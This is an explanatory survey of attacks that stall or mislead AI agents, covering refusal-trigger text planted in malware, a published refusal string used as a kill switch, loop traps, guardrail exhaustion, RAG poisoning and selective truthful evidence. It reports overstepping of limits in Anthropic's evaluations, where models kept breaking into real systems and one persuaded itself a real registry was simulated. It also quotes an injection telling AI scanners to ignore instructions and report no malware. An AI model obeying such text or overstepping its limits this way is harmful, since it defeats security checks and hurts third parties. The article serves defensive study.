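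The tests covered eight models from the generation of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With one planted text per question, the attack blocked 65% to 97% of questions on one dataset and roughly 25% to 69% on two others. For GPT-4, it blocked 79% on the first dataset and about 25% on the others. Since the forbidden request has nothing to do with the user's question, one text can also block several questions. When the attacker knew how the system searched its documents, 785 planted texts reached 3,724 of the first dataset's 4,232 questions.

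Retrieving more documents made this attack more successful, probably because a guardrail refuses whenever any part of the input looks dangerous. Adding harmless documents cannot offset the one that triggers the refusal, whereas in the running sum of log-odds, several honest reports can outweigh a planted one.

Robots controlled by language models have a similar weakness. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026), researchers played short phrases that sounded like safety warnings into a robot's audio channel, and the model halted the robot. Several different warnings worked better than one warning repeated, which suggests that the models treated variety as corroboration, even though every phrase came from the same attacker. Instructing the model to be wary of such phrases prevented some full stops, but the robots then got stuck acknowledging warnings or raised false alarms,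 and they responded less well to real hazards. Vehicles that brake for spoofed obstacles face the same trade-off between resisting false warnings and responding to real hazards.

### Refusal triggers in malware

In 2026 malware authors began adding text to their code to trigger safety refusals in the models that inspect it. Many software teams now have a language model read a suspicious package before they install it. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a sample of the Shai-Hulud worm that the security company JFrog found in June. The worm spreads through packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. The file opened with text that resembled a request for classified information about weapons, followed by the malicious code.

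Attackers who target AI scanners usually try to get a clean verdict, for example by planting a note that the file is a harmless test. The attacker behind this sample instead tried to prevent any verdict. If the scanner refuses to continue, nobody receives an analysis of the malicious code.

JFrog gave the file to several models through chatbots, programming interfaces (APIs), a coding agent and a local installation. Claude's guardrail stopped the analysis in every mode. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but Gemini's guardrail blocked the response through the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the malicious code.

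These differences came from the guardrail, a separate filter around the model, rather than from how well the models understood the code. In the blocked cases, the model had already begun to describe the suspicious code when the guardrail deleted the response and substituted a refusal. Testing a model in a chat window may therefore mislead a security team about how a scanner built on the same model's API will behave.

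Similar text turned up in Python packages. According to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*, researchers at the security company Socket judged that whoever wrote the text was "likely" trying to provoke a refusal. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes an assessment that conventional detection, including pattern searches and rules about how a program behaves, still works on these files. The trick therefore mainly threatens those who let a language model decide first. It is unclear who is using it. The worm's complete source code became public on 12 May 2026, and Zscaler, another security company, is less certain who was behind the activity after that date.

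The security company ESET found the same method in an attack on a target in Ukraine and named it GuardBreaker. The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had placed a request for help with a nuclear weapon in a script comment, which had no effect when the script ran. The script was meant to install a program the group uses to deliver further malware. ESET also describes an npm package that repeated one flattering phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) before it reached the malicious code.

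These files are good evidence that attackers are trying to stop AI scanners, but there is much less evidence that they have succeeded. JFrog's tests show that the method can stop commercial models in the laboratory, at least with the settings of June 2026. Neither JFrog nor ESET reports a victim whose scanner failed because of the text. ESET infers from the comment that UAC-0099 expected its target to use an AI system, but the group may have been guessing.

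### A test string that worked as an off switch

The one reported successful attack outside the laboratory used a string that Anthropic had published for testing. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that the string made Claude refuse on demand, so that developers could check how their software handled refusals. Claude also refused when the string appeared in a web page, a file or a tool's output. If the harness kept that text in the conversation history, every later request failed too, until someone removed it. By May 2026 Anthropic had changed the behaviour, and the string no longer works.

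*The Refusal String Attack* (March 2026), a blog post signed by an AI agent called tom, reports that somebody put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page. The agent ran on Claude and fetched the page on a schedule, and each time its session ended without an error message. The logs recorded usage policy violations, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong. Removing the agent's Wikipedia task did not help, probably because the string was still in its stored context. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The fix was to clear the stored context and add a filter that replaces the string before the model reads it.

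The person who planted the string left a comment about testing "the claude killswitch", so the intention is clear. The only evidence of the damage is this first-person account, although it matches Frichette's description of the string's effects. A filter can easily remove a single fixed string but not the malware texts, because any wording alarming enough to trigger a guardrail will work.

Some people used the string to defend their websites. Aphyr, a blogger tired of spam written by language models, added it to every page of the blog. When Aphyr tested it by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a page, the system paused the chat. Even before Anthropic's change, the defence did not always work, because Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of the current one, and the string needed certain formatting. It had no effect on other companies' models.

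The string also stopped readers who wanted a summary of a post, not just spammers. The agent observes the same thing whether a site owner is keeping it out or an attacker is sabotaging it. The difference is who has the right to decide what happens on that page. One reader asked whether the string would also make Claude refuse to work in a code repository, and Aphyr was inclined to try it. In a repository, the string would have halted a colleague's coding agent as well as a stranger's.

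### Tasks that never seem finished

An agent that works in a loop must keep deciding whether it has finished, and the model that decides is usually the same one that reads the untrusted content. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked this decision by planting text in material that the agent would retrieve. Some texts gave false figures for how much of the task remained. Others cited an invented authority that required more checking, or praised the agent and encouraged it to continue. Such text raises the standard that the agent thinks it must meet before it stops, without necessarily lowering its confidence in its answer.

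The researchers tested eight models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 60 tasks that required research, calculation or file use. Simple prepared texts multiplied the number of steps by 2.33 on average. LoopTrap is an automated attacker that finds out which kinds of text influence a particular agent, then writes new text to suit the task. It at least doubled the number of steps in 86.3% of cases, ranging from 71.8% for GLM-5 to 98.3% for GPT-4o mini. Its attacks made agents take 3.57 times as many steps on average and use 3.93 times as many tokens, the fragments of text by which providers usually charge. In the worst case, an agent took 25 times as many steps.

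The success rate is somewhat higher than an attacker could expect in practice. LoopTrap had 20 rounds for each combination of agent and task, could revise its text between attempts, and scored a success if any round worked. Someone who plants a web page for a stranger's agent would have to test it on a similar agent first, and the result might not carry over. The tools were also simulated.

Doubling the number of steps makes a task more expensive, but it blocks the agent only if time or money runs out before it answers. Limiting the steps and then forcing an answer should therefore be a good defence, because a trapped agent often already has what it needs. Search agents that kept querying a broken tool answered many questions correctly when forced to answer. Agents were also harder to trap when they could check their own answers. Texts that invoked an authority multiplied the steps by 3.58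 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on mathematics questions.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Agents*, had earlier tried a cruder attack, a command to keep repeating the last action. In 144 simulated test cases, it raised the failure rate from 15% to 59% for agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 9% to 32% for GPT-4, and from 10.5% to 88% for Claude 2. But they put the command in the user's own instruction, where an outside attacker usually can't write. They also built two working agents, one for email and one for analysing data files, and tried putting the command elsewhere. A second version of the attack told the agent to carry out an irrelevant action.

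| Location of the command | Email agent: loop | Email agent: irrelevant action | Data agent: loop | Data agent: irrelevant action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 90% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Incoming email or data file | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent's memory | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The middle row is the relevant one for planted observations, and its figures are far lower than the first row's. The data agent mostly calculated with its files and paid little attention to sentences in them. But when the attacker controlled the data agent, its reports trapped a downstream email agent in 80% of tests.

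Asking a model to screen for such commands did not work well. When asked whether an instruction might be harmful or break the rules, the models flagged every attempt to steal data but none of the loop attacks, because repeating an action is not harmful in itself. Asking about deliberate malfunction caught 20% of the loop attacks when the model saw the full prompt.

Many agents wait for a second model, called a guardrail, to check each proposed action, so text that traps the guardrail can stall the agent too. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, planted text that resembled the guardrail's own safety checklist, and the guardrail worked through the extra items as if they were part of its job. Texts developed on one small open model made eight other models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, write 13 to 63 times as much as usual. Earlier methods, such as planting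 an unrelated puzzle, increased the output to at most 1.2 times its usual length, because the guardrail inspected the puzzle instead of trying to solve it. The researchers found that more capable models could write even longer analyses because they followed the planted structure more faithfully.

When agents share a guardrail, an attack on one also delays the others. In one test, four agents took turns using the same guardrail, and a single poisoned document occupied it for more than 12 minutes. Agents with harmless work waited about two minutes each, and the system completed 23% less work overall.

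### Contradictions that the agent can't resolve

Contradictory evidence can also keep an agent from finishing. An attacker can leave the package-installing agent undecided by matching each honest report with a forged one, but reading more helps as long as honest reports outnumber forged ones. With a 95% threshold, even starting odds and a likelihood ratio of 4 for each report, the agent needs three more reports on one side than on the other. If the honest sources are all correct and a fraction f of the reports is forged, spread evenly among the rest, the agent has to read about

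3 / (1 − 2f)

reports before it can act. That is three reports with no forgeries, six if a quarter are forged, 15 at 40% and 30 at 45%. At 50% the agent never reaches its threshold. An attacker with well under half of the reports can therefore still exhaust an agent that has a fixed budget.

Requirements can also contradict each other. Suppose one planted document forbids installing any package without approval from a certain office, and another forbids contacting that office. An agent that tries to obey both has no permitted way to finish, and more evidence about the package won't help. It needs a rule about whose instructions to follow. If the harness gives the user's instructions authority and treats retrieved documents only as information, neither document binds the agent.

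Zhou and colleagues planted conflicting statements about risk in a project's documentation to attack coding agents that rate the risk of their own actions. The agent's reasoning grew to about 26 times its normal length on average. They estimated that safety checks in a task of 15 actions would take almost an hour instead of about two minutes. The agent also began to rate some harmless actions as highly risky, which it had never done without the attack. Later experiments directly measured how often contradictory documents and mazes of links stall an agent completely.

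### When a stop counts as approval

The effect of a blocked check on the rest of the system depends on a decision its designers made in advance, sometimes without noticing. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that shopped on a test website. Without an attack, the agent completed five of ten tasks. They then gave the guardrail 30 seconds to judge each action and planted text that slowed it down.

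When the software blocked every action that the guardrail had failed to judge in time, it stopped 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks. When the software allowed such actions, the agent completed six tasks, more than it had without the attack, because the guardrail no longer stopped legitimate actions by mistake. Anyone who monitored only the completion rate would have thought that the system had improved. In one of the six tasks, the agent entered payment details and submitted an order although the guardrail had timed out on ten of the eleven steps.

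The same choice determines what attackers can achieve with the refusal triggers in malware. If a scanner refuses to analyse a file and the software records that nothing was found, the attack gives false reassurance instead of just blocking the analysis. Cohen warns against this and recommends passing the file to conventional analysis, an isolated test environment or a person. ESET also advises that a missing result should trigger further checks.

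A refusal can itself be evidence. Suppose the package-installing agent has three favourable reports, which put the odds that the package is safe at 64 to 1, and then runs a scanner that refuses to answer. If the scanner refuses to analyse one in 1,000 safe packages and one in 20 malicious ones, a refusal is 50 times as probable when the package is malicious. The odds fall to about 1.3 to 1, a 56% probability that the package is safe, and the agent should not install it without further checks. If the software instead counted the refusal as a clean scan with a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds would rise to 256 to 1.

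Treating refusals as warnings also lets attackers keep others from installing a safe package by adding alarming text to it, perhaps in a contributed comment or a test file. Sending every such case to a person avoids automatically accepting a malicious package or rejecting a safe one, but ESET points out that attackers could cause delays by steering agents towards actions that need human review. Whether stopping is safe depends on the task, and a fallback that suits a package installer may be unsafe for a machine that is already moving.

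## Observations that make an agent wrongly confident

A falsely reassured agent is harder to detect than a blocked one because it finishes its task and reports success, whereas a blocked agent leaves an unfinished task that someone eventually investigates. In the package example, false reassurance took six forgeries and blocking took one. Attackers can reduce the number of forgeries needed by crowding out the honest reports, giving the agent a reason to discount them, or changing what it believes before it starts reading, and some attacks need no false observations.

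### Forged documents

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives two conditions that a forged document must meet to change a RAG system's answer. The system's search component converts the question and every stored document into lists of numbers, then passes the few documents whose numbers are most similar to the question's to a language model. The retrieval condition is that the forgery must be among those documents. The generation condition is that the model must give the attacker's chosen answer when it reads the forgery. A text that closely matches a question may not support any particular answer, so the researchers built each forgery from two parts, one for each condition.

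Researchers added five forged passages per question to a database of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, simulating an attacker who could not read the database, query the model or examine the search component. Systems running on PaLM 2 and GPT-4 still gave the attacker's answer to 97% of 100 questions, although a manual check put GPT-4's figure at 92%. Passages designed only to be retrieved succeeded 3% of the time, and passages optimised only to force an answer succeeded 2% of the time because the search never returned them.

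Those models are long out of date, and the 97% is weaker evidence of their credulity than it seems. The system fetched five documents per question, and on average 96% of them were forgeries, so the model saw almost no genuine evidence. In the package example, five forged endorsements were not enough, because the agent also read three genuine warnings. If it reads only the top five results and the forgeries fill all five places, the odds are 1,024 to 1. When an agent reads only a few results, an attacker can hide genuine sources by adding false ones. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation of the search results as a separate class of attack from forging evidence and from planting it in a database.

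### One document against several

Later attacks work even when the model also sees unpoisoned documents. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) limited the attacker to one document per question. Under that limit, PoisonedRAG's success rate on the Wikipedia questions fell to between 52% and 69%, depending on the model. Their attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded on 85% to 97% of the same questions with four models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Fetching 30 documents instead of five made little difference.

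A CorruptRAG document mentions the correct answer, describes it as outdated, and claims that newer information supports a different one. Like an ordinary forgery, it adds its own weight to the running sum of log-odds, but it also cancels the weight of the honest documents, since an old page is no evidence about something that has changed since. If the package-installing agent believes a forgery saying that its three warnings concern an earlier version, the warnings have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the attacker needs three forgeries, including that one, instead of six. A question-answering system is even easier to mislead, because it usually has no action threshold and gives whichever answer looks more likely.

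The defences that Zhang and colleagues tested fit this explanation. Adding correct documents cut the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG text from 69% to 14%, but cut CorruptRAG's only from about 96% to 80%. Extra correct documents help little if the model already treats them as outdated. Zhang and colleagues also used a language model to screen the documents for attacks. It caught 95% of planted instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG texts, and it wrongly flagged 20% of harmless texts, so against CorruptRAG it was worse than no screen.

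ToxicRAG, from Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), presents the same idea as a story. The forged document contains the old answer, a made-up account of the events that overturned it, and claims that several named institutions now accept the new one. One document per question succeeded in 61% to 91% of cases, which matched the best earlier method or beat it by up to 11 percentage points. But all four target models had only four to eight billion parameters, and the document collections were small. For the Wikipedia questions, the researchers kept only 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 forgeries, so nearly half the collection was false and the forgeries had little competition in the search. Success was lowest on the largest collection, which had 9,139 genuine passages, though its questions were also different.

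A single page has also misled commercial systems. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on a personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. It put him first and cited a championship that does not exist. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain explains that the site gets little traffic and that he got the idea from a tip that other people were already manipulating chatbots this way. Within 24 hours, according to his account in the Namibian Sun, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the ranking. Claude did not repeat it, and the other systems sometimes flagged the article as a possible joke.

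This was an easy target because no other page covered the subject and could contradict the false one. An attacker who can choose the question can look for similar gaps, such as a newly published software package with no reviews. The OECD's database of AI incidents records the case as *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026). Gizmodo found that Google and ChatGPT later stopped repeating the claim, and Google's answer mentioned a misinformation case. Correcting one well-known falsehood does not show that these systems would reject a new one.

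### Forged assurances

Some attackers leave the incriminating evidence in place and add a statement that it is harmless. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early attempt in a malware sample uploaded anonymously to a public scanning service in June 2025. The file contained text telling any AI model that read it to ignore its instructions and report that it found no malware. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 both disregarded the text and continued the analysis. The sample looked unfinished because it displayed the data it collected instead of sending it anywhere, so its author may only have been experimenting.

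That text was an indirect prompt injection because it contained an order to the model, whereas a reassuring comment is meant to work as evidence. In March 2026 the internet company Cloudflare (2026) found scripts on its network with thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, meant to convince AI reviewers that the code was legitimate and safe. Cloudflare then tested 100 scripts that it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, mostly phishing pages and tools for disguising internet traffic. It scattered between one and 1,000 reassuring comments through each script and asked seven models for a verdict, making 18,400 calls in all.

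Attackers gained most against one of the cheaper models, whose detection rate fell from 90% to 67% when each script contained 20 comments assuring an AI reviewer of the programmer's innocence. For the other six models, the change ranged from a five-point fall to a ten-point rise. Averaged over all seven, detection was 68.0% without comments and 67.4% with 20. With 1,000 comments the average rose to 74.6%, and one model's rate rose from 65% to 91%. Honest programmers rarely write even one such comment, so a thousand of them are evidence of guilt, and most of the models treated them that way.

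Cloudflare also concludes that the comments work best when they make up less than 1% of a file. Detection in that group was 53.3%, compared with 67.3% for untouched scripts and about 98% where comments filled more than a quarter of the file. But the share of comments depends on the size of the file. Twenty comments are a tiny part of a very large script, and they can be a large part of a short one. Size had a huge effect before anyone added a comment:

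| File size | Scripts | Detected without comments | Detected with 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

Weighting each row by its number of scripts gives an overall detection rate of 66.8% without comments and 66.9% with 20 comments. The largest files make up a third of the set. If they made up about half of the group with less than 1% comments, their size alone would lower that group's detection rate to 53%. Comments may still have a small effect among the largest files, where adding 20 lowered detection by about five points, compared with a gap of more than 75 points in detection between the largest and smallest files.

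Those files were mostly ordinary library code. Some were too long for a model to take in, so Cloudflare had to shorten 47 scripts and may have cut malicious lines from some of them. Models also missed malicious lines that did fit. Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the analysis. This defeats the reassurances, but it doesn't help against an attacker who buries a few malicious lines in megabytes of genuine code, because that method doesn't rely on telling the scanner anything false.

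### False context

An attacker can also misrepresent the agent's situation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group, which the company attributes to the Chinese state, used the coding agent Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, so the operators told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was taking part in defensive tests. They also divided each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked routine on their own. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

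Here the false observation came from the agent's own user, who normally has more authority than a web page. The claim was also very hard to disprove from inside the task, because an authorised test and a real intrusion involve the same login pages, weak passwords and databases. Each observation is about equally probable in either case, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a belief planted at the start can persist through thousands of further observations. Evidence that could distinguish the two has to come from outside the task, for example from the owner of the target system. In this case, the sustained pattern of activity led to the group's detection.

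Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 test runs in which Claude models might have reached the internet. The models practised breaking into fictional companies. In the runs that went wrong, their instructions said that everything was a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor. In six runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Nobody was attacking the models, but the false statement in their instructions had the same effect as a forged one would have had.

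The three models involved handled the warning signs differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package in the public registry for Python software, and noted that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the registry was simulated, partly because the year 2026 on the system clocks looked staged to it. Fifteen real systems ran the package. When automated scanners began installing it, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.
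- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

Mythos 5 kept believing it was in an exercise despite evidence that its target was real. Realistic details alone were weak evidence, because builders make security exercises realistic on purpose. But the model also spent a long time trying to obtain a phone number and an email address, which few exercises would require, and it never reconsidered. Six runs can't show how common this is, and the models had a reason to continue because their task was to break into something. Anthropic also cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison, although the newest model behaved best.

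### Forged tool results

Agents check their own work with tools, and an attacker can mislead them by forging the results. The more reliable a check normally is, the more a forged result raises the agent's confidence. Suppose a coding agent runs a set of tests that working code passes 95% of the time and broken code passes 5% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 19, enough to raise the agent's confidence that the code works from 50% to its 95% threshold. It would take three forged documents like those in the package example to do the same. If the code under test can write to the log that the agent reads, malicious code can forge a pass.

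The closest controlled evidence is Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic experiments, in which models kept less of their own prior when a wrong number came from a tool than when a user proposed it. False results can also arise without an attacker. In the espionage campaign, Claude sometimes told its operators that it had obtained passwords that turned out not to work, so they had to verify everything it claimed. When one agent's report is the next agent's observation, an invented success has the same effect as a forged one. A harness can guard against forged test results by rerunning the tests in an environment that the code under test can't alter. Asking the model to read the log more carefully would not help, because a well-forged log is identical to one from a real pass.

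### Hiding part of the truth

Hiding the warnings in the package example could not by itself reassure the agent, but hiding warnings can reassure an agent that still has favourable observations. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Deception through Half-Truths*, studied an observer who sees some facts about the present and uses Bayes' rule to predict the future. An attacker sees all the facts first and may hide a limited number, but can't change any. The observer doesn't know that anyone is choosing what to hide, and fills each gap with the usual probability for that fact. They proved that in some cases, as the number of facts grows, the observer's belief ends up as far from the correct one as possible.

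The idea behind the proof fits a simple example. A machine undergoes 1,000 independent checks before it starts. Each has a 0.7% chance of finding a fault, and one fault makes the machine unsafe. Typically about seven checks find something, and the chance that none does is below 0.1%. The attacker hides the seven bad results and leaves the 993 good ones, all of them true. The observer gives each missing result its usual 99.3% chance of being good:

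probability that the machine is safe = 0.993⁷ ≈ 95%

The observer is now confident enough to start a machine that has seven faults. The same method can also stop an agent from acting, because if all 1,000 results are good and the attacker hides any eight of them, confidence falls to 94.5%, below a 95% threshold.

The calculation goes wrong because the observer assumes the gaps are accidental. An observer who knew that only fault reports go missing would draw the opposite conclusion from the same seven gaps. An agent should therefore treat a missing result from a source that normally reports as an observation, much as a scanner's refusal to process a file can be evidence about that file.

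Estornell and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find the best facts to hide in every case, even approximately. This offers little protection because it applies to the hardest cases. The choice is obvious in the machine example, and they give a fast method for finding the best choice when each fact contributes linearly to the prediction.

### True fragments and a false story

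A selection of true statements can also suggest something that none of them states. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, call this cognitive collusion. They built an attacker from several language-model agents that picks true reports about an event, words and orders them to suggest a target claim, and posts them from separate accounts without ever stating the claim as fact. One target claim was that a certain police officer was the first victim of the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. The posts placed the officer at the scene when the attack began and later reported the officer's death, and the model reading them inferred the order of deaths.

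The reports came from Twitter threads about six news events, and the 1,090 target claims were rumours that had circulated at the time. Each model first summarised the posts without seeing the target claim, then judged whether they supported it. The average acceptance rate across 14 models was 74.4% for commercial models and 70.6% for open ones. Individual rates ranged from 42.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest Claude model in the test, to 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku. The arrangement of the posts mattered a great deal, since acceptance of the Charlie Hebdo rumours fell from 77% to 27% when a single prompt replaced the team of attacking agents.

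These rates measure unsupported belief more than false belief. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than known to be false, and a model could have accepted a claim because it remembered the event. The researchers also conclude, on thin evidence, that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible. Asking two small models to reason step by step raised acceptance by three to five points, but the largest of the GPT-4.1 models was the least susceptible of them.

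An attacker with thousands of true reports to choose from can find a few that seem to support a rumour, whether or not the rumour is true. A correct Bayesian would therefore give such posts little weight, for the same reason that they would give a forged report none. The models mistook the attacker's selection for a fair sample. Checking each post against the facts would not have exposed the problem, because each post was true.

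A follow-up, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), examined how individual posts produce the effect. The researchers measured each post's influence on six open models by showing it alone, then removed the most influential post from the full set. Removing it lowered the models' odds for the rumour about 15 times as much as removing a random post did. But when the researchers inserted the same posts into ordinary reporting about the same event, the models' belief in the rumour hardly changed on average. Unlike independent observations, these posts depended on the others around them for their influence, so a filter that scores documents one at a time would probably miss them. The models also responded in much the same way to sets of posts that did establish their conclusion, so a post's influence can't be used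 to tell whether it misleads.

The researchers therefore built a monitor that warns the agent when a set of posts strongly promotes a claim but no single post, if accurate, would establish it. The warning appeared for 91% of the attacks and 4% of ordinary reports in chronological order. The monitor is much worse at distinguishing attacks from sets of posts that use the same method to promote a true claim. About three in five of those sets contained no post that established the claim, so most of them would also trigger the warning. The monitor has the most difficulty recognising conclusions that rightly depend on combining several reports.

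Four models became 5.6 to 29 percentage points more accurate when they received the warnings and could also answer "uncertain". Even in the more favourable of two settings, their accuracy reached only 68% to 77%. The test contained 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and declining to accept a rumour counted as correct. An agent that accepted nothing would have scored 66%, so much of the gain could have come from models becoming more reluctant to accept any claim, whether true or false.

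## Experiments that measure both failures together

In the package example, moving the action threshold made one attack harder and the other easier, while adding genuine evidence made both harder. Similarly, a defence that makes the agent warier of everything it reads reduces one failure but increases the other, whereas one that helps it distinguish forged reports from genuine ones reduces both. Few experiments count both failures, so most cannot show which effect a defence has.

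### Poisoned searches and circular citations

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) placed a program between agents and their tools to rewrite what the tools returned. They ran more than 11,000 tests on five agents built on models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek V3).

In the first group of tests, the agents judged whether claims were true after a search that returned ten passages. Without forgeries, they were wrong 7.9% of the time. One forged passage in ten raised the rate of false belief to 40.2%, three raised it to 55.8%, and five to 57.9%, so most of the increase came from the first forgery. Forgeries in the neutral tone of a news agency misled the agents most often, at 54.8%, compared with 42.4% for formal texts full of citations and 36.9% for rumours.

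The false-belief rate is the share of wrong verdicts among the runs in which the agent gave a verdict. It excludes abstentions, so an agent that declined nine questions and got the tenth wrong would score 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 43.3% to 36.2% when the number of forgeries rose from three to five. The rate doesn't show whether the model recognised more forgeries or declined more of the questions it would have got wrong, which would be a blocking failure.

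The other tests tried to trap the agents. Each agent had to review the research on a topic using a database of 9,878 genuine papers and some fake ones, which the researchers had added and which cited one another in a circle. An agent that followed these references could keep circling until it ran out of tool calls. Qwen2.5 entered the trap in 96.1% of runs, GPT-4o in 94.6%, DeepSeek V3 in 74.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3% and Llama 3 in 5.6%. Llama's rate was low because it did so little. It both opened a paper and followed a reference in only eight of its 450 runs, and it entered the trap in seven of those eight.

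An agent counts as having entered the trap once it opens a single fake paper, so entering is a much weaker result than being stopped. Agents that entered made about four look-ups on average, two of them on fakes, and fewer than 1% of all runs ended in repeated circling. Many agents finished the review and recommended a fake paper as a key source, sometimes with high confidence, which is closer to false reassurance than to blocking.

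### Whether one weakness predicts the other

Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false content and avoiding traps are separate abilities. They trained a statistical model to predict which poisoned searches would succeed and used it to predict which traps would, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5, and these predictions scored 0.55 and 0.58. The features that make one attack succeed, such as the wording of a forgery, are therefore little help in predicting whether the other will succeed.

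They also write that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other, which would be a trade-off. Their results for individual agents do not support this. Apart from Llama, which barely took part, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both tests and Qwen2.5 did worst on both. A smaller repeat with newer models, using about 100 scenarios per test for each, gives a similar picture:

| Model | False belief, half the passages forged | Entered the trap | Look-ups spent on fakes |
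|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 46.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 52.8% |

The two models that were hardest to deceive were also the two least likely to enter the trap. Five models are too few to establish a correlation, but nothing here suggests that resisting deception made an agent easier to trap. One possible reason is that the same scepticism protects against both attacks, since an agent enters the trap by mistaking a fake paper for a real one. A trade-off is more likely with jamming and planted contradictions, because they exploit an agent's caution.

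### Caution without an attacker

In a preliminary test of defences, Zhan and colleagues did find that scepticism made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Telling the agents to scrutinise what their tools returned cut the success rate of poisoned searches from 41% to 14% and of the citation traps from 48.5% to zero. But the agents also began to reject genuine tool results, and the share of ordinary tasks they completed with no attacker present fell from 83% to 54%. Another defence, a filter that removed improbable text, reduced completion to 48%. Loosening the filter raised completion to 58% while still reducing successful attacks, so part of that drop came from a badly chosen setting.

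Agents can also be too sceptical of cautious language. The researchers worded each claim both cautiously and confidently, for example with "results suggest" or "results prove". The agents rejected 14.5% of true claims when they were hedged and 6.8% when they were confident. Hedging made little difference to false claims, which the agents got wrong 43.1% of the time when hedged and 45.7% when confident. An attacker might therefore make agents more likely to reject an honest report by hedging its wording, without changing its content.

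That finding rests on very few errors. The percentages correspond to about ten rejections among some 70 hedged claims and five among some 70 confident ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The whole increase came from Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no difference between the two versions of the true claims, and Qwen2.5 rejected slightly more of the confident ones.

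### Adopting a forgery or refusing to answer

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, measured deception and refusal separately. They gave five newer models a tool for searching 197 million web documents and tested them on three sets of 100 questions. Each question required facts from several documents. The attacker added one forged document per question, which appeared in the search results only if it ranked high enough against the genuine ones.

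A language model read each agent's full record and labelled the outcome. The outcome was adoption if the agent relied on the forged document as evidence, even if its final answer was correct. It was paralysis if the agent noticed a contradiction caused by the forgery and refused to answer because of it. An answer counted as accurate only if it was correct and there was neither adoption nor paralysis.

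One of the attacks, AuthChain, writes a document designed both to rank highly in the search and to look authoritative. The researchers ran it against agents with no warning and against agents whose instructions described known attack strategies and urged suspicion of documents that matched them. These are the averages over the three question sets, with the unwarned agents' figure first:

| Model | Adoption | Paralysis | Accuracy |
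|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 63% → 43% | 2% → 14% | 33% → 39% |
| Qwen3-Max | 56% → 27% | 4% → 13% | 40% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51% → 25% | 9% → 24% | 38% → 48% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 42% → 19% | 4% → 13% | 43% → 54% |
| GLM-5.1 | 43% → 6% | 4% → 4% | 52% → 81% |

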